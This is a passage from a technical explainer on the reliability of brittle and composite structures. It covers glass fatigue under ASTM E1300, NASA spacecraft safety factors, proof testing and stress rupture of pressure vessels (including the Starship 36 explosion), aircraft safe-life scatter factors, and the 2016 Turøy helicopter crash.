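Building designers use a simpler rule. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Determining Load Resistance of Glass in Buildings* (2024), the American standard E1300, gives a static fatigue constant of 16 for all types of glass. In the usual theory, life under a steady stress is then proportional to 1/σ¹⁶, so a stress 10 per cent higher shortens it by a factor of 4.6.

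The same rule gives the long-term strength from a short test result. Thirty days is 864,000 times as long as three seconds, and 864,000^(1/16) is 2.35. Glass that can bear a certain load for three seconds can therefore bear only 1/2.35, or 43 per cent, of that load for thirty days.

The flaw grows before the glass breaks, but any warning comes late because growth speeds up so sharply that the flaw hardly changes for most of the glass's life. With a constant of 16, about half the life has gone by the time the flaw is 10 per cent deeper, and less than 1 per cent remains once its depth has doubled. That is under six hours for a pane that breaks after thirty days, and up to four weeks for one that lasts ten years. Four weeks is long enough to act if anyone can detect the change, but detection is difficult because, according to NASA, a crack typically extends unseen beneath the visible flaw, to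 about three times the visible depth.

### Glass in buildings

A designer using E1300 starts with a chart for the thickness and dimensions of the pane. The chart gives the three-second load at which no more than 8 panes in 1,000 should break. The designer then multiplies by a factor for the type of glass and the duration of the load. ASTM lists these factors for a single pane:

| Type of glass | Load lasting 3 seconds | Load lasting 30 days |
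|---|---|---|
| Annealed (ordinary) | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Heat-strengthened | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Fully tempered | 4.0 | 3.0 |

If the chart gives a load of 2 kilopascals (kPa), an annealed pane can take a gust of 2 kPa but only 0.86 kPa of snow that lies for a month. The static fatigue constant accounts for the difference. A fully tempered pane of the same size can take a gust of 8 kPa and a month of snow at 6 kPa. Duration matters less because tempering leaves the surface in compression, and a load has to overcome that compression before it can pull a flaw open.

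The charts use a surface parameter m of 7 and assume glass weakened by several years of minor abrasion. At that m, the stress at which 8 panes in 1,000 break is the median strength divided by about 1.9. Lowering the breakage rate to one in a million would mean dividing that stress by a further 3.6.

Norville, Morse and Soules explain in *Glazing Design By ASTM E 1300* that 8 in 1,000 is the chance of breakage when the full design load first occurs. It is therefore not directly comparable with the yearly targets for structures, which are often near 1 in 100,000. If the design load has a 1 in 50 chance of occurring in any year, it breaks about 1 pane in 6,000 a year. The standard also excludes glass floors, balustrades and structural members. The figure is older than the standard, since American designers were already using charts based on 8 in 1,000 in the 1960s, according to the trade magazine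 Glass Canada.

Norville and colleagues object to designers' common shortcut of checking the highest stress in a pane against a single permitted value. No single value corresponds to a breakage rate of 8 in 1,000, because the chance of breakage depends on how much of the surface is under high stress. Suppose two panes have the same stress pattern and peak stress, but one has four times the area. The larger pane has four times as many flaws in each stressed region, so if 8 in 1,000 of the smaller panes break, about 32 in 1,000 of the larger ones do.

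### Glass in spacecraft

NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets a minimum safety factor of 1.4 against breakage for metal structures. For glass on uncrewed spacecraft, the minimum is 3.0 if each item passes a proof test. Designers may rely on analysis alone for glass that holds no pressure, but the minimum is then 5.0.

These factors apply to an "allowable" strength, which NASA's engineers have to approve. NASA warns that published strengths for glass can be misleading and are almost never suitable for its applications. It accepts an allowable based on a Weibull curve or the proof test, among other options. A designer can also assume 1,000 pounds per square inch (6.9 MPa), which gives a working stress of 2.3 MPa with a factor of 3.0.

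Annealed glass in crewed spacecraft needs a safety factor of 3.0 at the start of its life and at least 1.4 at the end. NASA justifies the higher factor by the wide scatter in the strength of brittle materials and their tendency to fail without warning, but does not say how much each reason contributes. The allowable stress is normally the stress the pane has already survived in its proof test, which accounts for much of the scatter before the factor is applied. The end-of-life factor also matches the factor for metal. Much of the gap between 3.0 and 1.4 therefore seems to cover strength the glass may lose in service.

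Designers also have to show that the glass will last four times as long as its mission. Under the E1300 rule, a factor of four on life equals only 9 per cent on stress, because 4^(1/16) is 1.09. NASA therefore adds a separate allowance on stress to the crack-growth calculation, from 10 per cent for a life of more than a year to 40 per cent for a week or less. By the same rule, 40 per cent on stress equals a factor of about 200 on life. NASA's exponential law would give somewhat different numbers. The shortest missions get the largest allowance because cracks near the end of their growth are the most sensitive to small errors in stress.

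### An untested tail

The main objection to Weibull design is that nobody observes a one-in-a-million failure in the laboratory. Standards for ceramics call for at least 30 specimens, and few laboratories test more because specimens are expensive to machine. Danzer and colleagues point out that 30 results cover failure probabilities only from about 1 in 60 to 59 in 60. Any design stress for a lower probability comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

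A set of 30 tests also leaves m uncertain by about 30 per cent either way, at 90 per cent confidence. An engineer who measures an m of 10 and divides the median strength by 3.8 would expect one failure in a million. The table shows what happens if the true m lies at either end of the confidence interval and the median is correct.

| True m | Actual chance of failure | Correct divisor | Correct divisor for a part of 100 times the volume |
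|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 18,000 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 13 | 1 in 57,000,000 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

For the ceramic with a median strength of 300 MPa, thirty tests can narrow the permitted stress in the large part only to a range of 23 to 75 MPa.

The fitted curve may also have the wrong shape. For example, a ceramic's internal flaws might give an m of 15, while scratches from rough handling on a few pieces follow a curve with an m of 7 and would break about 1 specimen in 100 at the characteristic strength. There is roughly a three in four chance that no specimen in a batch of 30 breaks from a scratch. The engineer then fits an m of 15 and divides the characteristic strength by 2.5 to reach a failure probability of one in a million. At that stress, scratches raise the real probability to about 1 in 59,000. Scratches dominate at low stress because the probability of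 failure from them falls more slowly as stress decreases.

A good fit to a Weibull curve is weak evidence that a material's strengths follow that curve. Danzer and colleagues used a computer to draw 150 samples of 30 strengths each from a true Weibull population. By their rough classification, only 25 to 35 per cent of the samples represented the population well. Another 15 to 25 per cent fitted a Weibull curve with a clearly different modulus m or average strength, and the rest looked like some other distribution. Samples from non-Weibull populations also often looked like Weibull samples. Telling the possible curves apart would take several thousand specimens. BSI's *Weibull statistics for strength data*, a standard for ceramics, covers only the Weibull distribution, so its users have to assume that distribution from the start.

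One proposed remedy is to add a threshold stress to the formula, below which nothing breaks. This permits higher design stresses, but Danzer and colleagues think it reflects what engineers would like more than how ceramics behave, and they consider the formula without a threshold safer. A small sample is also not enough to estimate the threshold reliably.

They recommend testing specimens of several sizes. A large specimen contains rarer and larger flaws, so its average strength shows how the material behaves further down the tail of the strength distribution. If one specimen has 1,000 times the volume of another, the stress that breaks half of the large ones would break only about 1 in 1,400 of the small ones. About ten large specimens are enough to estimate that stress. The original 30 tests on silicon nitride gave an m of 15, but results from larger and smaller bars suggested a value nearer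 20. For a failure probability of one in a million, the higher value lowers the divisor from 2.5 to 2.0. The method works only if the large specimens have the same kinds of flaws as the small ones and the finished part.

Other engineers avoid designing for very low failure probabilities. E1300 goes no lower than 8 in 1,000, a probability that tests on a few hundred panes can begin to check. If a design needs a much lower probability, engineers can use a cautious lower bound for m instead of the best estimate, or screen out weak items before use.

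NASA makes the strength of tempered glass less dependent on the flaw distribution by requiring the surface compression from tempering to be at least twice the tension that the highest expected load produces. With 69 MPa of compression, the minimum that ASTM accepts for fully tempered glass, the load may add no more than 34.5 MPa of tension. Even at twice that load, the surface has no net tension to make shallow flaws grow.

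Designers of annealed windows assume that a flaw is present from the start. NASA requires them to assume it is at least 0.0457 mm deep and to calculate its growth in fully moist conditions. The calculation needs no Weibull modulus, but it is valid only while no real flaw is deeper than the assumed one. Contact with a hard object can easily make a deeper flaw, so the panes need protection from the day they leave the factory.

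## Proof testing, and tanks that burst under constant pressure

Engineers can use a Weibull curve to estimate how many weak parts a batch contains, but not to identify them. A proof test finds the weak parts by breaking them on the test bench, where the manufacturer loads every part once, above its service load. Every part that survives was strong enough on the day of the test, whatever the true distribution of strengths.

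### Cutting off the weak end

Suppose parts made of the ceramic with a median strength of 300 MPa and a Weibull modulus m of 10 each have to bear 150 MPa in service. Without a proof test, about 1 part in 1,500 would break at that stress. If the manufacturer first loads every part to 200 MPa, 1.2 per cent of them break, and no survivor should break at 150 MPa. Based on the Weibull curve alone, the stress could be only 78 MPa for a one-in-a-million chance of failure, so the test nearly doubles the usable stress.

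Let F(σ) be the share of untested parts that break at or below a stress σ. After a proof test at σ_p, the share of survivors that break at or below σ is

G(σ) = [F(σ) − F(σ_p)] / [1 − F(σ_p)]

for any stress above σ_p, and zero for any stress below it. The test does not make the remaining parts stronger. It only removes the ones that would have failed first.

An engineer who has misjudged m still gets the same protection, as the next table shows for a proof stress of 200 MPa.

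| True m | Share of parts that break in the proof test | Chance of failure at 150 MPa without a proof test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.0% | 1 in 185 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 13 | 0.4% | 1 in 12,000 |

An error in m changes how many parts break in the proof test, but in all three cases the survivors can bear 150 MPa. The number that break is also evidence about the weakest parts. If the manufacturer tests 1,000 parts and 40 break instead of the expected 12, more of the parts are weak than the original 30 specimens suggested.

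All this assumes that parts keep their strength after the test. A part that only just passed at 200 MPa can lose up to a quarter of its strength before it breaks at 150 MPa. If every part loses 25 per cent in service, there are still no failures, but at 30 per cent about 1 in 84 of the parts that passed breaks, compared with 1 in 42 without the test. Engineers call a point like this a cliff edge, because a small change in conditions there makes the outcome abruptly worse.

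### A minimum life for glass and ceramics

Glass and many ceramics lose strength under load because their flaws slowly grow. In the 1970s the materials scientists Anthony Evans and Sheldon Wiederhorn worked out the minimum time a part will last after passing a proof test.

They started from the largest flaw that could have survived. At the proof stress σ_p, the stress intensity K at its tip was just below the fracture toughness K_Ic, or the part would have broken. K is proportional to stress, so at the lower service stress σ_a it starts at no more than K_Ic × σ_a/σ_p. If the flaw deepens at a speed proportional to K^N, K needs at least this long to climb back to K_Ic:

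t_min = (B/σ_a²) × (σ_p/σ_a)^(N−2)

The constant B combines the toughness, the shape of the flaw and the speed of growth, all of which laboratories can measure. (The exact result subtracts 1 from the last term, which makes no practical difference when N is large.)

Suppose N is 16, the value that American designers use for window glass, and B is 3 MPa²·s, an assumed figure. A pane that must bear 10 MPa has passed a proof test at 30 MPa. Its minimum life is (3/100) × 3¹⁴, which is about 143,000 seconds or 40 hours. A proof test at 40 MPa raises the minimum to 93 days, and one at 50 MPa raises it to 5.8 years. The formula contains no Weibull modulus because the test sets a minimum strength for every pane that passes, however much the panes vary.

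The guarantee depends on the value of N, however. If N is 15 and B stays the same, the guaranteed life falls from 5.8 years to 1.2. Flaws also grow during the proof test, including while the load comes off, so a pane can pass and still end up slightly weaker than the proof stress. Testers can limit this by unloading quickly and keeping the glass dry. The formula also assumes that nobody scratches the pane after the test.

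### How a tank bursts when its pressure has not changed

Most rockets and spacecraft store gas in composite overwrapped pressure vessels (COPVs), like the helium bottle in the Falcon 9 lost in 2015. The carbon fibre and resin wound around the tank provide most of its strength. A full tank can store as much energy as several pounds of explosive, so a burst usually destroys the vehicle.

The American standard for these tanks, AIAA S-081B, calls for a proof test at 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum expected operating pressure. One batch that NASA bought for research had an operating pressure of 4,300 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 300 times atmospheric pressure. The design burst pressure was 6,450 psi, which is a burst factor of 1.5. The proof pressure was 5,425 psi, about 1.26 times the operating pressure. (The metal liner can also crack. NASA's *COPV Damage Tolerance Life Demonstration Guidelines*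 (2025) treat that danger separately: engineers assume a detectable crack is already there and show that it would not cause failure within four times the expected number of pressure cycles.)

A proof test is short, but a tank may stay full for years. Some composites break under a constant load that they have already borne for hours or months, which engineers call stress rupture. In *Interrelationship of Nondestructive Evaluation Methodologies Applied to Testing* (NASA, about 2007), Leifeste called it perhaps the most insidious way for a composite overwrapped pressure vessel (COPV) to fail, because the burst is sudden and typically comes without warning.

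*Mechanics Leading to Stress Rupture Failure* (Parker and Prosser, 2026), a NASA memorandum published in March, explains the process by how fibre and resin share the load. When the tank fills, both stretch by the same amount. Carbon fibre is about 50 times stiffer than resin, so it takes nearly all the load. In the memorandum's example, where fibre makes up 60 per cent of the volume, the fibres carry 98.7 per cent of the load and the resin 1.3 per cent.

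The pressure then stays constant, but the resin slowly relaxes, as plastics do under a steady pull, and its share of the load passes to the fibres. Some of the weaker fibres may break, which puts more load on their neighbours. If the tank was already close to its limit, the remaining fibres in one region can no longer carry the load, and the tank bursts. It fails in the same way as a tank under rising pressure, except that the last bit of load comes from the resin.

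The resin can only give up what it carries, so there is a limit to this extra load. If f is the fibre's share of the volume and E_f and E_m are the stiffnesses of fibre and resin, the fibre stress can rise by at most

(1 − f)E_m / (f E_f) = (0.4 × 5.69) / (0.6 × 291) = 0.013, or 1.3 per cent.

That figure is for fibres that all run in the direction of the load. The fibres in a real tank run in several directions, and some break, so the rise is larger. Fibre stress can't be measured directly, but carbon fibre doesn't creep, so its stress rises by the same percentage as the stretch, or strain, of the whole winding. Researchers had recorded the strain of 17 small tanks held at high pressure for about eight weeks (1,385 hours) each. Extrapolated to ten years, the measurements give an average rise in fibre stress of 3.3 per cent, with a statistical upper bound of 5.4 per cent.

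Suppose three tanks stand at the same pressure, and the stress in their fibres will rise by 3.3 per cent over ten years. The first tank can bear 1 per cent more than its present load and bursts early. The second can bear 3 per cent more and bursts years later. The third can bear 10 per cent more and never bursts. The burst times follow from differences in strength that existed from the beginning, even though they look random. The resin relaxes fastest at the start, which fits the results of tests, where most failures come soon after the tanks reach full pressure.

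If this account is right, passing a proof test is stronger evidence of long life for a carbon tank than for a glass pane. A flaw in glass grows faster as it gets larger, so the test can guarantee only a minimum life. The extra load on carbon fibres levels off, so a tank with enough strength to spare should last indefinitely.

### Why engineers doubt accelerated tests

Engineers have usually estimated the risk of stress rupture by holding tanks or strands of fibre far above operating pressure, recording when they burst, and fitting a formula to the times. They then extrapolate the formula to operating pressure and the length of a mission.

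Phoenix, Kezirian and Murthy (2009), in *Bayes Analysis and Reliability Implications of Stress-Rupture Testing a Kevlar/Epoxy COPV*, studied 40-inch-diameter tanks for the Space Shuttle orbiter, wound with Kevlar instead of carbon. Their model makes life proportional to 1/s²⁴, where s is the fibre stress as a fraction of its breaking stress. The breaking stress came from only two burst tests, which conflicted. In service, s was 0.599 on one reading of the tests and 0.653 on the other. This 9 per cent difference in stress changes the predicted life by a factor of about 8, which is (0.653/0.599)²⁴. How widely lifetimes scatter was also disputed, and with that included, the predictions differed more than tenfold.

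NASA tried to settle the matter by keeping one old tank at its operating pressure and raising the temperature to speed up the test. The team calculated that if the tank survived for a long time, the probability that the more favourable stress estimate was correct would rise from 50 to 95 per cent. But they could learn almost nothing from one tank about how much lifetimes vary, and they estimated that they would need to test at least six to get a clear answer.

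Tests on carbon tanks need much more acceleration because carbon rarely fails at moderate overloads. NASA's research programme held the small tanks at 1.33 to 1.60 times their operating pressure, the upper end of which is above the design burst pressure. At such high overloads, the equivalent time in service depends heavily on the exponent in the formula. If carbon had Kevlar's exponent of 24, one day at 1.6 times the operating pressure would count as 1.6²⁴, or about 79,000, days in service, which is 217 years. With an exponent of 20, it would count as 33 years.

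The second memorandum, *Proof Test Screening as a Mitigation Against Stress Rupture Failure* (Parker and Prosser, 2026), lists several objections to this method. At such high pressures, a tank may not fail by the process that would break it in service. A statistical model also needs many failures, and bursting that many full-size tanks costs too much, so researchers test small tanks or single strands instead. In at least one case, strands did not represent small tanks made from the same fibre and resin. In *Advances in Stress Rupture Modeling*, a talk on work for NASA with carbon strands, Driscoll (2024) reported that a proper analysis of the data contradicted accepted theories of stress rupture.

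Most structural design relies on fixed margins, and engineers have no agreed rule for how reliable a tank must be to fly. So even if an estimated reliability of 0.9999 is correct, which it may not be, they have no standard for judging whether it is high enough.

The tests are also hard to carry out. NASA planned to keep 74 of the small carbon tanks at the highest pressure for about 53 days, but a mishap at the facility released the pressure from 65 of them after 15 hours. An earlier programme, which began in 1998, connected its tanks to a single supply. According to Leifeste, whenever one burst, the others lost pressure, and the interruption affected the later results.

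### Does a proof test weaken the tank?

If weak tanks burst first under constant pressure, a proof test should remove the tanks most likely to fail by stress rupture, as well as those that would burst on filling. Engineers had proposed this before, but it did not become accepted practice. The main objection was that a proof test may break some fibres, so a tank could pass the test but be weaker afterwards.

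A tank can burst only once, so the same tank can't be tested to failure both with and without a prior proof test. Parker and Prosser instead compared groups of supposedly identical specimens, some of which had already survived a heavy load.

The first comparison used strands of carbon fibre and resin. Researchers pulled 63 of them straight to failure and set out to hold another 730 for a week at 330, 351 or 372 lb. Of the 730, 22 broke as the load was being raised, so they count as ordinary strength tests and bring the first group to 85. Another 48 broke during the week. The researchers then pulled 155 of the 660 survivors to failure. The strengths of these 155 strands and of the 85 with no earlier load fell along the same Weibull curve. The holds were harsher than a proof test, since the load equivalent to operating pressure was about 210 lb and a proof test at 1.5 times that would be 315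 lb. Parker and Prosser acknowledge that the 210 lb figure is an approximation, made without a validated model of how the winding shares its load.

The second comparison used the small tanks. Sixty-six were burst without an earlier hold at high pressure, and 44 were burst after surviving a hold of 15 hours to about four and a half years. Another 75 survived the hold but were not burst afterwards. The two groups again fell along one curve, this time a lognormal one. Neither comparison showed a detectable loss of strength.

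Assuming that strength has a coefficient of variation of 5 per cent, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 5 × √(1/85 + 1/155), or about 0.7 per cent, for the strands and about 1.0 per cent for the tanks. These tests could easily have missed a real loss of strength smaller than twice the standard error. The weakest specimens also break during the hold, which raises the average strength of the survivors. In the strand test about one in ten broke, which would raise the average by about 1 per cent and hide a loss of the same size.

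A loss of 2 or 3 per cent might therefore have gone undetected. That matters little when the proof pressure is at least 25 per cent above the operating pressure. A bigger concern is that averages are little help in detecting a rare tank that loses much more strength than the rest.

The tank comparison also has no group without a proof test. Every tank had already gone through its normal proof test and one other overload at the factory, so the results show that a further overload does no detectable harm, but they don't show whether the first one does. The strands fill this gap because they had never borne a load before, but Parker and Prosser warn against treating strands as tanks.

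They also argue on physical grounds that a tank must pass through the proof pressure before it bursts, and that it suffers the same damage at that pressure whether or not someone pauses there. Readings from sensors that detect the sound of breaking fibres support this. When a tank is filled a second time, the sensors detect no new damage until the pressure is close to its previous maximum.

### A rule based on strain

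Parker and Prosser propose to measure how far each tank stretches instead of predicting when it will burst. The method needs three strains, all in the direction of the fibres:

- M, on reaching the maximum expected operating pressure
- P, at the proof pressure
- L, the estimated strain after a full service life at operating pressure

Engineers measure M and P directly. To estimate L, they hold the tank at operating pressure for a small part of its intended life, record how the strain grows, and extend the curve. They then express the other two strains as percentages above M:

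PM = 100 × (P − M)/M and LM = 100 × (L − M)/M

The tank is acceptable if LM × SF < PM, where SF is a safety factor that allows for measurement errors and differences between tanks. This means the fibres should always stretch less in service than they did in the proof test, by some margin.

A proof test at 1.25 times the operating pressure gives a PM of about 25. For LM, Parker and Prosser use 5.4, the upper bound from the 17 small tanks, so the available safety factor is 25 ÷ 5.4, or about 4.6. It would be 7.6 with the average growth of 3.3, or 9.3 with the upper bound and a proof test at 1.5 times the operating pressure. If a tank's winding stretches by 1 per cent at operating pressure, the stretch reaches 1.25 per cent in the proof test and, at worst, about 1.054 per cent after ten years.

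This factor of 4.6 means that the strain could grow 4.6 times as much as expected before reaching the proof strain. It is not comparable with a factor of safety on load, and the proof pressure is still only 1.25 times the operating pressure.

Engineers can apply the rule to the tanks that will fly, since a hold at operating pressure does not use them up. They also need far fewer tanks, because each one gives a continuous record of strain, whereas a burst test gives a single result. They still have to extrapolate from eight weeks to ten years, but no longer from very high pressure to normal pressure.

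Parker and Prosser had no strain records at operating pressure, so the figures come from small tanks at pressures above normal. They expect this to make the estimate cautious, but they want data on each flight design before anyone relies on the estimate. The rule also applies only under the conditions of the proof test. Much higher temperatures or radiation could weaken the material, making the proof strain no longer a safe limit.

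The calculation also assumes that the fibre itself does not creep, which holds for carbon but not for Kevlar, so the Kevlar tanks of the Shuttle era would need a different argument. The flight record is reassuring, but it cannot confirm the rule because it would look much the same whether the rule was good or mediocre. COPVs have destroyed space vehicles, but Parker and Prosser know of no documented case in which stress rupture was the sole cause.

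### The loss of Starship 36

On 18 June 2025 SpaceX was loading liquid oxygen and methane into Ship 36, an upper stage of its Starship rocket, for an engine test in Texas. The stage exploded before the engines lit and wrecked the test stand. Nobody was hurt. A nitrogen COPV near the nose soon became the suspected cause. CBS News' *SpaceX Starship upper stage explodes during countdown to engine test firing* (2025) quoted SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, as saying that preliminary data suggested the tank had "failed below its proof pressure". If so, he added, it was the first such failure for the design. Spaceflight Now's *Next Starship explodes on test stand* (2025) reported SpaceX's statement that these tanks had nothing in common with those on its Falcon rockets.

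Two months later, SpaceX attributed the explosion to "undetectable or under-screened damage" in the COPV, according to *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (2025). The company did not publicly say what had caused the damage, or whether better inspection with the methods available at the time could have found it.

If the tank had passed its proof test and the early data were right, it must have lost strength afterwards. A proof test cannot guard against that, because it only shows that the tank was strong enough when it was tested. A tank that is just strong enough to pass at 1.25 times its operating pressure can lose 20 per cent of its strength (1 − 1/1.25) and still hold at operating pressure. If a dropped tool or a knock during assembly reduces its strength by 25 per cent, it will burst before it reaches operating pressure.

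This does not conflict with the results of Parker and Prosser, who tested whether high pressure weakens a sound tank, not what happens after someone damages one. Their strain rule does not account for damage either, because a damaged winding may break at a strain it survived when new.

SpaceX's changes address this gap. *SpaceX Starship Flight 10*, an account on GlobalSecurity.org, lists a lower operating pressure, further inspections and proof tests, stricter screening with a new method for finding internal damage, and external covers. The lower pressure helps whatever the cause of the damage. SpaceX did not say how much it lowered the pressure, but a cut of 10 per cent would raise a proof factor of 1.25 to 1.39, and the tank could then lose 28 per cent of its strength without bursting, instead of 20.

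The covers protect the tanks during assembly and show marks if something hits them, even when the blow might leave no trace on the tank's surface. Astronomy's *SpaceX dissects Starship issues ahead of Flight 10* (2025) also mentions their use in identifying faults. Inspectors can use a mark to decide where to look for damage, but not to measure it.

The extra proof tests take place after the tank is installed in the vehicle and before any reactive propellant is loaded. They catch damage from transport and assembly, which happens after the factory test. If a tank bursts at this stage, there is no methane or oxygen around it to ignite. Repeated testing makes sense only if the tests themselves don't damage the tank. Parker and Prosser's data are encouraging for sound carbon tanks, but they come from another design. A dented tank might lose strength at each test and pass the last one just before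 it fails.

Some failures also depend on conditions that a simple pressure test leaves out. In September 2016, a Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad in Florida while SpaceX was loading propellant. Investigators believed that super-cold liquid oxygen had collected in buckles between the liner and the winding of a helium COPV. According to CompositesWorld, the buckles alone would not burst a tank, but trapped oxygen could break fibres, or ignite as fibres rubbed together. A proof test without liquid oxygen around the tank would not have revealed the problem at any pressure.

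COPV accidents have continued since the changes to Starship. In October 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *На полигоне SpaceX взорвался баллон высокого давления* that a COPV had exploded at SpaceX's test site in McGregor, Texas, and started a fire that burned down one of the company's facilities. iXBT did not give a cause or identify the tank's design, so the accident is not yet evidence for or against the new measures.

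## Retirement by age, derating and duplication for parts that cannot be inspected

A proof test can show that a part is strong enough when it enters service, but it may be impossible to inspect the part afterwards. Whether replacing such a part at a fixed age helps depends on why it fails. Metal under repeated load accumulates damage, so an old part is more likely to break than a new one. A cosmic-ray neutron can make a transistor fail, but an old transistor is no more likely to fail this way than a new one.

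Suppose an operator retires parts at 20,000 hours, and half of them would last at least 100,000. If the parts fail by fatigue, with the scatter usual in aluminium aircraft structures, about 1 in 3 million breaks before it is retired. If failures are random in time, 13 per cent of the parts fail before retirement, and their replacements are just as likely to fail in the next 20,000 hours.

### Retiring parts before they crack

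A part's safe life is the age at which it must leave service because of fatigue. In its 2005 guidance for small aeroplanes, the US aviation regulator (the FAA) treats a safe-life part as having failed as soon as it has a detectable crack (*Fatigue, Fail-Safe, and Damage Tolerance Evaluation of Metallic Structure*). The manufacturer usually hasn't shown how fast a crack would grow, so the FAA assumes that any crack could be catastrophic.

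To find the safe life, the manufacturer repeatedly applies flight loads to one or more copies of the part until they crack, then divides the average life by a scatter factor. The lives of identical parts can differ severalfold, and their logarithms follow a bell curve. *Development of a Scatter Factor Applicable to Aircraft Fatigue Life* (1966) reviews test results that support this lognormal pattern, with a standard deviation that stays constant within certain limits.

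Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm (base 10) of life. The average logarithm from n tests has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. A part in service also varies around the true average, with a standard deviation of σ. The gap between the part and the test average therefore has a standard deviation of √(σ² + σ²/n), or σ√(1 + 1/n). The designer sets the safe life z of these standard deviations below the test average. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing lives, so

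scatter factor = 10^(zσ√(1 + 1/n))

For a 1 in 1,000 chance that a part cracks early, z is 3.09. With a σ of 0.14, the usual value for aluminium structures, one test gives a factor of 4.1 and four tests give 3.0. An unlimited number of tests would lower it to 2.7, because more tests improve the estimate of the average but don't reduce the variation between parts.

The FAA sets z at 3.511, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 4,500. Its formula gives these factors for different metals:

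| Metal | σ | Scatter factor after one test | Scatter factor after four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloys | 0.14 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Steel of moderate strength | 0.17 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Titanium alloys | 0.20 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| High-strength steel | 0.25 | 17.4 | 9.6 |

The two wings of one test aeroplane generally count as two tests. If one cracks at 100,000 hours and the other at 200,000, their geometric mean life is 141,421 hours. This is divided by 4.0, the factor for two aluminium specimens, so the wings must be retired at about 35,400 hours. A typical wing still has three-quarters of its life left at that age, but nobody can tell which wings are typical.

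Weaker evidence requires a larger factor. The factor is 3.7 after tests on three complete aluminium structures. It rises by half, to about 5.6, if the manufacturer tests only the critical components, and to at least 8 if the manufacturer relies on calculation. The usual calculation takes the number of load cycles at each stress, divides it by the number that would cause failure at that stress, and adds up the results. In theory the part fails when the total reaches 1, but test parts have failed at totals from 0.5 to 2.

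The load estimates also have to be accurate. The FAA warns that 1 per cent more stress can shorten fatigue life by more than 5 per cent. At that rate, an actual stress about a third higher than estimated cancels a safety factor of 4 on life.

Flight hours can also be a poor measure of age. On a typical small aeroplane, the change of load from ground to air and back causes two-thirds to three-quarters of the fatigue damage to the wing. The FAA assumes flights of 0.65 hours for ordinary unpressurised aeroplanes, or about 1.5 flights an hour, but a student practising landings may make six landings an hour. If two-thirds of the damage comes from the ground-to-air cycle and the rest accumulates at the usual rate, the training aeroplane's wing ages nearly three times as fast per flight hour. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to count each practice landing as a separate short flight.

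### Assuming that the crack is already there

A safe life is valid only if the part starts out as sound as the test specimens. An unnoticed factory flaw can make the part fail long before its safe life ends. In the alternative approach, damage tolerance, engineers assume that the part has a crack from its first day. They take the largest crack that inspection could have missed, put it in the worst place, and calculate or test how long it takes to cause failure.

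NASA applies a factor of four to the number of pressure cycles for the liners of composite overwrapped pressure vessels (COPVs). The agency used to call this method "safe-life", although it assumes the liner already has a crack and safe-life usually assumes it has none. The worst place for a crack is not always where the stress is highest, because it also depends on the metal's thickness and properties there, and on the smallest crack that inspection can find in that type of metal or weld.

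Suppose an inspection can miss a crack 0.2 mm deep, the liner leaks when a crack reaches 0.8 mm, and cracks double in depth every 200 cycles. A missed crack could then cause a leak after 400 cycles, so the tank may serve for a quarter of that, or 100 cycles. If the inspection can miss a crack 0.4 mm deep, a leak could occur after 200 cycles, and the permitted life falls to 50. This method can cover a part that will never be inspected again, as long as the first inspection was good enough and the whole service life fits within the limit.

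If the limit is shorter than the service life, inspectors must look for the crack again before it becomes dangerous. The part must also keep enough strength while cracked. The FAA's guidance once allowed a scatter factor of 3 instead of 4 for structures with an inspection programme based on crack growth. The FAA now also requires proof of strength after damage before it accepts the lower factor.

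### The gear that broke at Turøy

On 29 April 2016 the main rotor came off an Airbus EC 225 Super Puma helicopter carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen, Norway. The helicopter had been cruising at 2,000 feet for about a minute, and the crew had received no warning. It crashed on a small island near Turøy, killing all 13 people on board.

According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), one of eight planet gears in the main gearbox had broken. Each of these gears turns on rollers that run along its inner surface. A crack started at a microscopic pit in that surface, grew beneath it, then turned outwards and split the gear. The gears jammed and the casing burst. The investigators thought debris in the bearing had probably scratched a roller and so caused the pit, but they found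 no direct proof.

Airbus had expected a damaged bearing to shed steel flakes, and magnetic plugs in the oil system to catch them long before the gear broke. Mechanics had to remove the gearbox once they had collected 50 mm² of flakes, or a single flake of 2 mm². The cracked gear had shed 28 mm² before its final break-up. Tests after an earlier accident showed that the plugs caught only 12 per cent of such debris, which would be about 3 mm² of the 28. At that rate, mechanics would have collected 50 mm² only after the gear had shed more than 400 mm².

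They found nothing in six inspections, the last of them about 15 flight hours before the crash. The oil cooler had trapped some of the particles. The helicopter also had a system that recorded vibration, but it could not detect cracks in planet gears.

Airbus had taken the gear assembly apart 260 flight hours before the crash and recorded no defects, so the crack took no longer than that to grow. It may have grown much faster, but the investigators could not work out a minimum time from the broken surface.

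The gear had a safe life of 20,000 hours, but this covered only fatigue in the teeth. Airbus had limited the bearing to 4,400 hours for reliability, without the fatigue analysis that supports a safe life. The gearbox had run for only 1,340 hours. The investigators described the assembly as "certified to a safe life but operated as damage tolerant". Airbus had not shown that monitoring would find damage in time.

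Fewer than one in ten of these gears reached their intended age, because overhaul shops rejected the rest for dents, corrosion or pits. Airbus did not routinely study the rejected gears to find the cause of the damage. In 2009, a planet gear broke from fatigue and brought down another model of Super Puma off Scotland, yet Airbus seems not to have cut open any rejected gears to look for hidden cracks between the two accidents.

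In *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, EASA, the European regulator, defended its actions after the 2009 accident, arguing that they should be judged by what was known at the time. Searchers had never recovered the piece of the 2009 gear in which the crack began.

After the Turøy accident, Airbus withdrew planet gears fitted with bearings from one of its two suppliers. Both broken gears had that supplier's bearings. Airbus also developed plugs that catch 50 per cent of the debris. British and Norwegian regulators let the EC 225 fly again in July 2017, based on the new plugs and a planned cut in the gears' life limit from 1,650 hours to 1,100. Of the two limits, only the lower one would have removed the Turøy gears in time. Even the lower limit gives weak protection if debris starts the crack, since debris can also damage a fairly new gear.

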